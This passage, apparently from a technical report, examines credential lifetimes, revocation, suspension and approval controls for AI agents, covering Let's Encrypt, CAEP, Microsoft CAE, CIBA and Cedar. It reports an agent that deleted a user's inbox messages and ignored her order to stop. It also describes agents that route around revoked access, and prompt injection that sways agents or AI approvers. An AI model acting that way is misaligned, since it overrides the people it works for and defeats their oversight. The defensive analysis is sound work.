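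*6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) announced that Let's Encrypt would issue 160-hour certificates to any site that requested them. Let's Encrypt doesn't plan to make them the default, because many site owners haven't fully automated renewal or aren't comfortable with such a short lifetime. Its default is falling from 90 days to 45. A CA/Browser Forum (2025) ballot is cutting the industry-wide maximum from 398 days to 47. According to the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Issuers still have to handle revocation for certificates with these longer lifetimes.

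APNIC doubts that any of these lifetimes is short enough, since attackers now work in minutes. The objection is stronger for agents' credentials than for websites' certificates, because a thief can use an agent's bearer token immediately, while a thief with a website's key usually also has to divert visitors to an impostor site. Revocation is also easier inside a company, which may run both the broker and the database, than on the web, where issuers had to reach browsers they didn't control. The web's experience is good evidence that automatic renewal can work at scale, but it doesn't show that a company should give up revocation.

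### How lifetime, theft and outages trade off

Suppose N workloads each hold one credential with a lifetime of T seconds and renew it after a fraction f of that lifetime. SPIRE renews its certificates halfway through their lifetime, so its f is 0.5. Each workload makes one request every fT seconds, so the broker issues N/(fT) credentials a second.

A thief who copies a workload's current credential gets one that is between zero and fT old. If thefts are equally likely at every moment, its average age is fT/2, which leaves the thief (1 − f/2)T on average. If the broker fails, the workload in most trouble is the one that was just about to renew, which has (1 − f)T left. All the running workloads can therefore survive an outage of at least that length. For 10,000 workloads, the formulas give:

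| Lifetime | Renewed after | Credentials issued per second | Average time left on a stolen credential | Outage that all running workloads survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 80 hours | 0.03 | 120 hours | 80 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 5.6 | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour | 54 minutes | 3.1 | 33 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 67 | 3.75 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

With f fixed at 0.5, shortening a credential's lifetime from an hour to five minutes gives a thief a twelfth of the time to use it, but the broker has 12 times the work and workloads can survive an outage only a twelfth as long. Renewing the hour-long credential later, after 54 minutes, reduces both the broker's work and the thief's time, but it also shortens the outage that workloads can survive.

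A thief can use a stolen credential, on average, for the guaranteed outage tolerance plus half the interval between renewals, because (1 − f/2)T equals (1 − f)T + fT/2. So if the shop wants its workloads to survive a 30-minute broker failure, a stolen credential will last more than 30 minutes on average, however often the workloads renew. Renewing every minute, with a lifetime of 31 minutes, would require issuing 167 credentials a second and reduce the average only from 45 minutes to 30.5.

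The same formula covers a change of policy. If an administrator bars an agent at a random point in the renewal cycle of its hour-long credential, the agent keeps its access for another 45 minutes on average and an hour at most.

These figures assume that the thief takes the newest credential and can't renew it. An intruder who controls the workload may be able to keep collecting new ones. The averages also depend on when thefts happen. A credential copied from an old log has less time left, or none, while one that malware captures at the moment of issue has its full lifetime. Each service also has to check the expiry time on every request, or at least close connections when their credentials expire.

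A prepared thief may need only a few minutes. The intruder exported data from Cloudflare's Salesforce system in three minutes, so a stolen five-minute credential would usually have lasted long enough. During the earlier reconnaissance, however, the intruder would have needed a new credential every few minutes.

### What short lifetimes cost

Expiry depends on the issuer's and the service's clocks agreeing. If a database's clock runs two minutes slow, it accepts expired tokens for two extra minutes. That adds about 3% to an hour-long lifetime and 40% to a five-minute one. The database might also reject a new token because the token's start time appears to be in the future. Issuers can avoid these rejections by backdating the start time. A certificate that Let's Encrypt issued for APNIC's article has a start time 58 minutes before a public log recorded it. Backdating by an hour is harmless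 on a 90-day certificate but impossible on a five-minute token, so very short lifetimes need well-synchronized clocks. Data centres can generally provide them, but a laptop or a device in a shop may not have one.

Broker outages are a more serious drawback, because every workload depends on the broker to renew its credentials. Kasselman and colleagues write that short-lived credentials remove the risk of downtime from expiry. This is fair for downtime caused by an engineer forgetting to renew a certificate, since renewal is now automatic, but not for downtime caused by a broker outage. Langley's answer for the web was "If the CA went down for six hours, nobody cares", which is about right when certificates last several days. With five-minute credentials, workloads would start to fail two and a half minutes into an outage.

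Supporters of expiry can reply that checking every request with the issuer is worse, because an outage at the issuer either stops the service at once or makes it accept requests unchecked. An operator can also run several brokers in different places. Neither reply helps a workload that starts during the outage, because it has no credential yet. This is a particular problem for just-in-time access, since an agent that requests a new credential for each tool will be stuck at the next tool even if its credential for the last one is still valid.

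The broker's average load is modest by web standards. Let's Encrypt's status servers answered about 140,000 requests a second, against 67 here, although a status server can reuse a stored answer while a broker has to evaluate a policy and sign something new. If each agent needs separate credentials for five services, the 67 becomes 333. A surge after an outage is a larger problem. After two and a half minutes offline, all 10,000 workloads with five-minute credentials would be waiting to renew, and a broker limited to 100 requests a second would need 100 seconds to serve them. If it didn't serve the oldest credentials first, some would expire in the queue. Operators can leave spare capacity and have workloads retry at random intervals so that they don't all return together.

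Some tasks also last longer than any sensible credential. The release agent's 15-minute key lasts long enough to upload a small file but might expire during a large upload over a slow connection. The program can split the upload into parts and renew the key between them, or the service can let an operation finish if it began before the key expired. The agent that waits overnight for a supplier's reply doesn't need access while it waits. It can let its credential lapse and request another in the morning, when the broker can check whether the manager still wants the work done. This requires software that can save its progress and treat a refused renewal as a normal event. If a program crashes halfway through a payment because its token expired, it may cause more harm than a longer-lived token would have risked.

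### Limits by clock, by task and by number of uses

A time limit is a guess about how long the work will take. The release agent's key stays valid for almost 15 minutes after an upload that took seconds. A credential tied to the task would end when the upload did. This is fairly simple for a build job, because the build service starts and stops the job and can notify the broker when the job ends. The broker then has to delete the account or notify the storage service, so a task limit is automatic revocation. If the message gets lost, the credential stays valid, so a task-bound credential still needs an expiry time.

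The end of an AI agent's task is harder to identify. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as software that keeps working until a terminating condition, which either the language model or the agent's own logic determines. If the model determines it, a hostile instruction in a support ticket could keep the agent working, and the credential would last until it stopped. A broker can rely on the end of a task only if something outside the agent reports it, for example when the manager closes the request or the storage service confirms that the file has arrived.

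A limit on the number of uses fits the upload even better, since the task was to write one file once. The CA/Browser Forum's rules let issuers choose a limit on time or on uses for request tokens, which applicants use to show that they control a website. A token with a timestamp can remain valid for up to 30 days, but one without a timestamp works only once.

To enforce a use limit, a service has to keep a record of accepted credentials that all its servers share, or a thief could use the same credential once at each. An expiry time keeps the record small. A service that receives 1,000 single-use tokens a second, each valid for a minute, has to store about 60,000 identifiers at a time, whereas without expiry the list would keep growing. A connection that drops during the upload is harder to handle, because the agent may not know whether the service has used up the credential, so it needs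 a safe way to check or try again. A use limit also doesn't stop a thief who uses the credential before the agent does, but the agent's upload then fails, which at least gives the operator a reason to investigate.

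## The view that access should be revoked as soon as conditions change

Waiting for a credential to expire after someone has noticed a problem can allow much more damage. Suppose the shop's monitoring system catches an agent copying customer records at 10:20, and the agent's credential expires at 11:00. At five records a second, the agent could copy 12,000 more by then. If the shop cut off its access within a minute, the agent could copy at most 300. AdminDroid, which sells management software for Microsoft 365, warns that a compromised agent can take data or change settings across several services "within seconds". This is a vendor's warning, not a measurement, but the intruder at Cloudflare needed only about three minutes for the final export.

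Revocation will often be too slow for an export that quick. The case for it is stronger for ordinary changes that a company often learns about immediately, such as a manager cancelling a task or the agent's owner leaving. The credential still works even though the reason for the access has gone. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to intervene while an agent's work is in progress, and expiry alone doesn't let them.

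Very short lifetimes also don't suit programs that read their credential only once, or uploads that take hours. Revocation makes longer lifetimes less risky. With day-long credentials, workloads could keep running through a broker outage of several hours, and the operator could still cut off a detected thief within minutes. If the revocation message gets lost, though, the thief may keep access until the credential expires.

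### How services learn that access has ended

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a way for a program to tell an issuer that it no longer needs a token. If the program submits a refresh token, an issuer that supports revoking access tokens should also cancel those that came from the same authorization. Only the program that received the token can make this request. In the Drift case that program was Drift, so a customer would have had to end the access through Salesforce's own controls. The standard is mainly for cleaning up abandoned tokens, and it states that it doesn't generally aim to counter theft.

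An RFC 7009 revocation request goes only to the issuer, so a service that checks signed tokens by itself will go on accepting the revoked token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), published as RFC 7662, describes a method in which the service sends each token it receives to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active. Revocation then takes effect at the next request. But if 10,000 agents each make one call a second, the issuer has to answer 10,000 queries a second. Reusing each answer for a minute cuts the load to about 167 queries a second, but a revoked token may then work for up to another minute.

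Entra ID, the login system behind Microsoft 365 and Azure, supports neither standard. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study by the German security company ERNW, reports that Microsoft left out introspection because it considered the overhead of an extra query for every call too high.

A status list lets a service check many tokens with one download. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a format that was awaiting publication as an internet standard in November 2026. The issuer gives each token a position in a row of bits, then signs and publishes the row. To check a token, the service looks up its position and finds that the token is valid, invalid or suspended. Those three values need two bits per token, so a list covering a million tokens is 250 kilobytes before compression. The issuer doesn't learn which token the service is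 checking. Here too, the status can be out of date, because services keep copies of the list. The draft's sample list allows a service to reuse its copy for 12 hours, which would be far too long for an agent's credential. An issuer can choose a shorter time, but services then have to download the list more often.

With an event stream, the issuer notifies the service of changes without waiting for a query. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, published final specifications for this in September 2025. Tulshibagwale (2025), in *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, explains that the Shared Signals Framework covers delivery, including how a sender and a receiver agree on the events to exchange and check that the stream is working. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025),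 in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, include events for a revoked session, a changed credential, a new risk level and a changed token claim, and write that the events can concern "human or robotic users".

Both companies have to build their side of the stream, and the receiver has to act on what it gets. Kasselman and colleagues require recipients to enforce a revocation "without undue delay" but give no specific time limit. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes uses for revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet company rules, but not for new risk levels. An operator therefore can't assume that a compliant receiver will respond to a new risk level, which may be the most useful event when an agent starts behaving strangely.

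Cloud providers can often avoid this coordination because they run both the issuer and the service. Amazon checks a role's permissions on every request, so an administrator can end existing sessions by adding a rule to the role. If the release agent received its key at 10:00 and something went wrong at 10:04, the rule would be:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
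    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
      "DateLessThan": {
        "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-01T10:04:00Z"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The deny rule blocks every action by any session that began before 10:04. It affects every job using the role, including harmless ones, but harmless jobs can obtain new sessions and continue. A thief who has copied the job's identity token can also obtain new sessions until the token expires at 10:05. The administrator should therefore change the trust policy first, to stop new sessions, and then add the deny rule with a slightly later cutoff time.

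Vault revokes a temporary database account by deleting it, so the database needs no new features. Vault links every lease to the login token that requested it, and links that token to the parent token that created it. An operator can revoke one lease, all the leases under a path (such as every account made from one template), or a login token along with all the tokens and leases below it. If the manager's agent created a child token for each sub-agent, revoking the agent's own token would also delete all the sub-agents' database accounts. If Vault can't reach the database, an operator can force Vault to drop the lease from its records, but the account may then remain in the database, untracked.

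Most delegation chains have no such tree. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, leaves it to each implementation whether revoking a token also ends the tokens that programs obtained with it. The upload agent's token might therefore still work after the release agent's token is revoked.

### Microsoft's longer tokens

Microsoft uses longer-lived tokens that services can reject before they expire. It had tried shortening token lifetimes, an approach it calls a "blunt object", and found that this made applications less reliable without removing the risk. It instead adopted continuous access evaluation (CAE), which is based on CAEP. If a program signals that it can handle an early rejection, Entra may issue it a token lasting up to 28 hours, compared with the usual 60 to 90 minutes. If an administrator disables the user's account, Entra sends an event to the service. The service rejects the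 program's next request and directs it back to Entra, which checks again whether the user should have access. Services also keep copies of some network rules, so they can reject a token as soon as it arrives from a forbidden address.

Microsoft's documentation says the longer token lifetime makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture". ERNW objects that this holds only if CAE covers every relevant event and revocation is immediate. In its tests, revocation took up to several minutes for some events. A thief whose activity triggers no event could use a 28-hour token for about 19 times as long as a 90-minute one.

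Few services support CAE, too. ERNW could read the tokens it requested for 740 of Microsoft's own services, and 33 of those services supported CAE. Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys, showed no sign of support, and neither did Azure Storage or the service that creates and deletes Azure resources. Only seven of the 33 issued the longer tokens. The other 26 had added revocation without lengthening the lifetime, which seems better. Administrators can restore the ordinary lifetime by setting a rule on how often users must sign in. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026), a commentary on these results by a writer who had been more optimistic about CAE, concludes that it covers much less than many administrators probably assume.

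Support is optional for the program too, so a thief with a stolen refresh token that the company hasn't tied to a device could request an ordinary access token, which CAE events don't revoke. Some changes in conditions also aren't on Microsoft's list of events, such as an administrator removing a user from a group. That change can take up to a day to reach the services, although the administrator can make it take effect sooner by revoking the user's sessions.

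CAE is even more limited for workloads. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, from applications that a company has registered for its own use. It responds when an administrator disables or deletes the application's identity, or when Microsoft detects a high risk. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that an administrator can also trigger revocation by marking an application as compromised. CAE doesn't cover managed identities, which Azure supplies to its own virtual machines and services so that nobody has to store a key. Microsoft's related policy for blocking risky workloads also excludes applications that a supplier offers to many customers, so it wouldn't apply to a product like Drift.

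Recent extensions of CAE have mostly covered human users. Microsoft's *Power Platform* (2026) describes bringing CAE to the business database Dataverse for users who log in interactively. AI agents have a separate kind of Microsoft identity, and the access policies for them take effect when an agent requests a token. These policies can block the request, but controls over a session already under way aren't available. A token the agent already holds would presumably work until it expired, so the policies could only stop the agent from getting a new one.

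### What should trigger revocation

An agent's access can lose its justification in several ways, and a different system usually detects each one:

| What happens | Where the news comes from | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends or someone cancels it | Build service or ticket system | Revoke the task's credentials |
| The agent's owner leaves | Staff directory | Suspend the agent until someone takes it over |
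| A tool or the language model changes | Deployment system | Refuse renewal until someone has checked the agent again |
| A credential appears in a leak | Secret scanner or outside report | Revoke it and issue a replacement |
| The agent makes unusual calls | Monitoring system | Reduce its scope and alert a person |
| Someone suspects prompt injection | Filter or reviewer | Suspend the agent and isolate what it read |

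The first three are matters of record. The shop's ticket system shows whether the manager has closed the request, so automatic revocation will rarely be wrong, though someone still has to connect the systems. Disabling the manager's account may end the tokens issued in the manager's name, but it doesn't affect the credentials of an agent with its own identity. Microsoft has administrators record an owner, who runs the agent, and a sponsor, who answers for its purpose. A company could use those records to find every agent that a departing employee owns or sponsors.

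A leaked credential and a prompt injection need different treatment. After a leak, the agent may still be working properly, so the operator can revoke the stolen credential and issue a new one to let the agent continue. The operator also has to find the source of the leak, or the new credential may leak too. After a prompt injection, a new credential doesn't help, because the hostile instruction is still in the material the agent is working from. The operator has to stop the agent and restart it without that material.

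Unusual calls are the hardest case because an investigating agent is supposed to do things it hasn't done before. Suppose the shop's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day, one of which is harmful, and monitoring flags 90% of harmful tasks and 1% of harmless ones. Monitoring would then raise about 100 false alarms a day and catch the harmful task on nine days out of ten. If every alarm revoked a credential, the shop would interrupt roughly 110 legitimate tasks for each attack it stopped. An outsider could also deliberately cause interruptions by filling support tickets with text that looks like prompt injection.

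### Suspending an agent and retiring it

An operator can suspend an agent temporarily or retire it permanently. During a suspension, the operator blocks the agent's access while someone investigates, but keeps its identity, settings and history so that it can resume. When retiring an agent, the operator should remove it from every trust policy, delete the accounts it used, and never give its identifier to another agent. Looker and colleagues define separate status values for the two cases, "suspended" and "invalid", although a service that receives either one should reject the token.

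Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes several ways to suspend agents. An administrator can disable one agent or a blueprint, the template from which a group of agents was made. During an incident, the administrator can also use a company-wide policy to block every agent from obtaining tokens, then reverse it later. Microsoft recommends first running the policy in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. It also warns that when some of its products can't use an agent identity, they may fall back to an ordinary application identity without the controls designed for agents. A suspension could therefore let the same work continue with less oversight.

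Blocking credentials doesn't stop the program that uses them. An agent that loses access may keep retrying, or look for another route to its goal, such as an old copy of the data in a folder it can still read. The operator should therefore also pause the process, and save its state if the task might resume.

Ending a suspension can take longer than starting one. Microsoft warns that after an administrator re-enables a person's account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes. If agents face similar delays, a false alarm that someone corrects within a minute could still keep an agent locked out for half an hour.

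### When access ends halfway through a task

SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, a guide to connecting the company's identity software to Entra, warns that long operations fail if a revocation event arrives partway through. Its example is collecting account records, which an administrator can presumably do again. Interrupting a task that changes several systems is riskier. If the release agent adds version 2.4.1 to the table of published versions and then loses access before uploading the file, customers' apps will try to download a file that doesn't exist. An agent that issues a refund and loses access before marking the order as refunded may cause a second payment.

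A database can undo a half-finished group of its own changes, but it can't recall a payment or an email. Revocation may also remove the access the agent would need to repair the damage. In their draft, Kasselman and colleagues ask recipients of a warning to reduce access in ways that include ending a session, lowering privileges and obtaining a new token with tighter limits.

For the shop's investigating agent, a graded response might block outgoing email and database changes but still let it read data. CAEP has a suitable event, and one of its samples notifies a service that the role in a token has changed to `ro-admin`. But which access to remove depends on the suspected harm, because read-only access prevents changes to the orders table but doesn't stop a thief from copying it.

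Another reply is to let the agent reach a safe stopping point. The program around the language model checks for a stop request between steps, and its designers arrange the steps so that each leaves the systems in a consistent state. The release agent would upload the file first and list the version afterwards, so that stopping between the two would leave only an unused file. If it had to stop at an unsafe point, a separate cleanup program with its own narrow credential could finish or reverse the change. Microsoft's system already has a similar delay, which may not be deliberate. When several people are editing a document together, a user who loses access may keep it until they close the document. Safe stopping is the wrong response to a stolen credential, because it depends on the agent's program cooperating and a thief will ignore the stop request.

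The gentlest response is to refuse the next renewal and let the current credential run out. The agent's program can find out when its access will end and use the remaining time to finish the step or save its work. This suits cases where a tool has changed or an owner has left, and another half hour of access probably does little harm. It works only if the credential is short-lived. With one of Microsoft's 28-hour tokens, an operator might have to wait more than a day for access to end. Short lifetimes therefore let operators save immediate cut-offs for the cases that need them.

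## Two views on who decides a request: a person or a policy

When the release agent requests its upload key, the broker issues the key without human approval because an administrator has already written a trust policy that allows it. The broker could instead hold the request until a person approves it. Some security teams want a person to decide every sensitive request. Others think people should write the rules and let software apply them to each request.

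### The case for asking a person

A person often knows the purpose of the work, which a written rule can only approximate. Suppose the agent investigating the shop's falling sales asks to email 4,000 customer records to an outside analytics firm. Every rule allows the request, because the firm is on the shop's list of approved suppliers and the agent has permission to send email. But the manager knows that the shop dropped the firm yesterday, and refuses. The administrator could write a rule about former suppliers, but would have to anticipate the problem first.

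Some requests give a policy almost nothing to check the agent's actions against. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a secure design for agents, sorts tasks by how much the user lets outside material determine what the agent does. If the user asks the agent to tell Jane that they are running 15 minutes late, the request specifies the whole action. If the user asks it to finish the catering jobs in Jane's email, the request specifies the sender and subject but not the actions. With "Do what Jane's email says", the user has apparently authorized anything the email contains, and the paper concludes that no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's. The user has to decide, and may need to check the email's claims first.

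A person can also answer for a decision afterwards. Surapani and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated, and to be open to challenge later. A security handbook by engineers at Google gives practical reasons to involve a second person. The second person may catch an honest mistake, and an employee who plans to misuse their access risks discovery. An outside attacker has to compromise two people or get a harmful change past a reviewer.

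These benefits depend on the approver being free to refuse. Google's engineers consider an approval system "of little value" if people can't say no. An engineer may not feel able to reject a request from a manager standing at the desk. The Google engineers suggest letting approvers refer such a request to a security team afterwards, or independently auditing a share of all approvals.

### How an approval system works

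Companies have long used approval systems for their human administrators, and some of these systems now accept requests from software. In Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, an administrator first creates an entitlement, which lists who may request a role, the longest time they may hold it, whether they must give a reason and who must approve. A requester asks for the role and can limit the request to particular resources. If the approvers agree, the system grants the role and removes it when the time runs out, unless the requester gives it up earlier. An entitlement can require two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each.

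The reason for a request is only useful if someone checks it. Google's engineers recommend structured reasons, such as a ticket number that the system looks up, so a requester can't enter a random number. The system could require that the ticket is open and concerns the same customer as the request. Checking matters more for AI agents, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any request, including one caused by a prompt injection.

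Google and Microsoft disagree about whether software may approve requests. Google Cloud lets administrators appoint service accounts and AI agents as approvers, and suggests using them to check tickets automatically. In Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, software identities can't approve requests, and people can't approve their own. Microsoft's rule is safer for a company that wants human judgement. A program that looks up a ticket is applying a policy, so Google's system can record an approval for a request that no person considered. A hostile instruction in the requester's reason could also influence an AI approver that reads it.

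Approval systems also need an emergency override. If the shop's database fails at 3 a.m., an engineer may not have time to find an approver. Google Cloud administrators can create an entitlement that selected responders may use without approval, and still require them to give a reason.

A different override is needed when the authorization system fails and refuses everyone. Google's engineers call this a breakglass mechanism and set four conditions for it. Only the team that keeps the service running should normally have it, and for network access it should work only from specific rooms with extra physical security. Someone should closely monitor every use, and the team should test it regularly. These conditions assume a human user. Giving an AI agent the override would be risky, because an attacker would only have to convince the agent that there was an emergency.

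### Sending the request to the user's own device

When an agent acts for a particular person, that person is often the natural approver. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (CIBA; Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines a way to reach them. Its examples include a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer at the counter and a shopper who authorizes a payment at a till by phone.

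Suppose the shop's agent needs the manager's permission to email a supplier. The agent's program sends the authorization server a request that identifies the manager and the scope it wants. The server immediately returns a request number and an expiry time, then contacts the manager's phone, where the manager logs in and approves or refuses. Meanwhile, the program can check for the result, by default no more than once every five seconds. Alternatively, the server can notify the program when the result is ready or send it the token directly. The agent never handles the manager's password, and the approval happens on a device that the agent doesn't control.

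CIBA has two optional protections against misleading prompts. One is a short message that appears on both devices, so the manager can match the prompt on the phone to the task on the computer. The other is a secret code that the program must get from the manager before the server will send a prompt, which stops strangers from flooding the phone with requests. The program isn't allowed to store the code, so this protection doesn't suit an agent that works overnight.

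The prompt may still give the manager too little information. The message is short by design, and the scope may be no more specific than "send email", so the manager may not see the recipient or the attachment. The program also writes the message, so a compromised program could write a misleading one. CIBA allows extensions that add details to the request, and an agent's operator would probably need them.

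CIBA resembles a control that Google's engineers call three-factor authorization, in which an employee starts a risky operation on a workstation and confirms it on a specially secured phone. This protects against an intruder who has taken over many of the company's workstations, but not against a dishonest employee, who would confirm their own request. Requiring a second approver protects against the dishonest employee, so Google's engineers suggest using both controls together.

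### When a click counts as authorization

Many agent programs have their own "approve" button, but Kasselman and colleagues say in their draft on agent identity that clicking it isn't authorization. The program must tie the click to a verifiable grant issued by the authorization server. Otherwise a faulty or compromised program could ignore the user's answer or report a click that never happened, and the service receiving the request couldn't tell.

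Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a failure of this kind. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The instruction was only text for the model to follow. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests how reliably models ask when a standing policy requires it, but a model that does well on it is still enforcing the limit on itself.

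Under the draft's rule, the researcher's agent would have needed a new token before deleting anything, and the server would have issued one only after she approved. The approval step works only if the agent's existing token doesn't already permit deletion, because otherwise the agent can delete the messages without her approval. An operator who adds this step therefore also has to remove the permission to delete from the agent's ordinary credential.

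Kasselman and colleagues suggest CIBA for these approvals but admit that it fits badly when the need for approval arises partway through a task, because only the program that wants access can start a CIBA request. If a mail service detects that an agent is about to delete 3,000 messages, it can't use CIBA to ask the user. It must refuse the request and rely on the agent's program to seek approval, keep its place in the task and try again. The draft leaves this problem for future specifications.

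### The case for deciding by policy

A written policy can decide requests quickly and consistently at any hour, without a person being available, and the administrator can test it before any agent makes a request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes a strong version of this argument. AWS advises companies to treat the language model as untrusted and to check each tool call at a gateway outside both the agent and its tools. It accepts that people should remain a safety net for critical operations, but argues that relying on them as the main control takes away the agent's autonomy and can lead to approval fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them. AWS sells the gateway, but its argument doesn't depend on using that product.

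The program that makes these decisions is called a policy engine. One widely used engine, Open Policy Agent, receives a description of a request as structured data, evaluates it against rules written as code, and returns a decision for the requesting software to enforce. Cedar is a more specialized language that AWS developed for authorization. *OpenKedge* (2026), which uses it to control changes by agents, puts its evaluation time at under a millisecond. A Cedar rule for the release agent might be:

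```cedar
permit (
  principal == Workload::"release-agent",
  action == Action::"upload",
  resource in Folder::"shop-releases/app"
)
when {
  context.branch == "main" && context.testsPassed
}
unless {
  context.versionAlreadyPublished
};
```

The rule lets the release agent upload to the app's folder if the code came from the main branch and passed its tests, unless that version is already public. Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. An administrator can also write `forbid` rules, which always override `permit` rules, so one `forbid` rule could stop every upload during a holiday. Cedar's documentation recommends never reusing identifiers, because a new agent named `release-agent` would inherit the old one's access.

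The decision is only as reliable as the facts in the request. Here the branch and test results should come from the build service, since a hijacked agent could misreport them. In AWS's example of a shopping discount, the model supplies the quantity ordered, but the customer's membership level comes from a signed token that the model can't alter. The membership level is therefore reliable, while the rule can only keep the quantity within limits.

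Cedar has no loops, which makes its rules easier to analyse. Software can turn a set of rules into mathematical formulas and check them against every possible request, which nobody can do with a human approver's future decisions. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member. In another, an administrator adds a condition to an exception. The change looks stricter but narrows the exception, so the new rule permits an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one would have blocked.

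The analysis can detect that rules contradict each other, but not that the shop dropped a supplier yesterday. Cedar also does not store earlier requests, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limitation for agents whose permissions depend on the order of their actions. For the rule above, the broker has to look up whether the version is already public and pass the result to Cedar.

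Someone also has to write the rules. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a team can describe a rule in ordinary language and have software convert it to Cedar. A language model drafts the rule, and the software checks that the rule refers to tools that exist and doesn't permit or refuse everything. A person still has to confirm that the rule means what the team intended. For accountability, Kasselman and colleagues accept any policy format as long as people can review the policy and the system keeps its versions. An investigator can then find out which rule allowed an action, and who changed it if the version history records that.

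### Letting a model judge or write the rules

A second language model can assess a request that no rule anticipated. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that people who see many such prompts stop paying close attention to them. In auto mode, a separate model reviews the conversation before each action and decides whether the action matches what the user asked for. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation that says this model blocks actions that go beyond the task, target unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to result from hostile text.

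In August 2026 Anthropic made this mode the default on several subscription plans. When the reviewing model blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approvals, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

A reviewing model might detect that emailing the customer list has nothing to do with investigating the shop's sales. A Cedar rule could block the email on those grounds only if someone had written that restriction into it. But the model may decide two similar requests differently, and nobody can test it against every possible request. It could also be vulnerable to the same hostile text as the agent, depending on how much of that text it reads. It could take the dropped supplier into account only if someone had recorded the change where the model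 could read it.

*Trident* uses a language model to write permissions and ordinary software to enforce them. In its main example, a user asks an agent to handle a caterer's email about a work event and pay the invoice. One model writes a policy from the user's request, the list of tools, and the limits set by the company's administrator. This model finishes before the agent reads the email and never receives the contents, so hostile text in the email can't change the policy.

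Because the email identifies the caterer, the policy uses a template that allows one payment of at most $5,000 to an account in the company's own vendor records. The software fills in the account later. The email can influence which of three approved vendors receives the money, but any new bank details in it have no effect. An attacker could still inflate the invoice up to the limit, because the company has no trusted record of how much it owes.

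The software also tracks earlier calls, so it can stop a second payment. If the agent needs something the task's policy doesn't allow, the user can approve it, but only within the administrator's limits. These fixed limits restrict both the agent and an approver who is tired or deceived.

### How much a person can review

Suppose the shop runs 20 agents, each making 15 requests an hour, and a person takes 30 seconds to review one. Reviewing all 300 requests would take 150 minutes every hour, enough to occupy two and a half people full time. If a policy decides 95% of the requests and sends the other 5% to a person, that person has 15 to review each hour, which takes seven and a half minutes. One person could do this alongside other work, but would be interrupted every four minutes on average.

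The saving depends on 30 seconds being enough to review each request. The remaining 15 requests are presumably the most serious, and the reviewer may need to open a ticket, read an email or call a supplier. At ten minutes each, they would take 150 minutes again. A company that wants careful human decisions therefore has to send people very few requests, or give each reviewer the relevant facts in advance.

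Operators usually divide requests into tiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three. The agent carries out routine, reversible actions automatically, notifies the user of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before anything irreversible or expensive. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests applying rules that refuse requests first, then rules that allow them, and sending everything else to a person. It classifies actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The shop's tiers might be:

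| Request | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up yesterday's orders | Nothing to undo | One table | Allow and log |
| Save a draft email | Yes | The manager's drafts folder | Allow and notify the manager |
| Publish a new version of the app | Only partly, once customers install it | Every customer | Ask the release manager |
| Delete the orders table | Only from a backup | The whole business | Refuse |

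Supporters of human approval object that whoever assigns the tiers decides in advance, without seeing the case. They can also argue that the tiers underestimate the risk of reading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts reading files in the automatic tier, but the Drift intruders did most of their damage by reading, and nobody can undo a disclosure. Tiers don't solve the aggregation problem either, because each small read falls in the lowest tier. The book also suggests that a system might learn to approve automatically whatever a user always approves. If the user had been approving requests without checking them, the system would then learn to approve those requests with no human review.

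Supporters of policy can object that the human tier fills up with cases nobody wanted to write a rule for. In one design that Yan studied, users choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Under an "ask" rule, the user still has to decide each request. The tiers also take work. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while fine ones become a burden to maintain.

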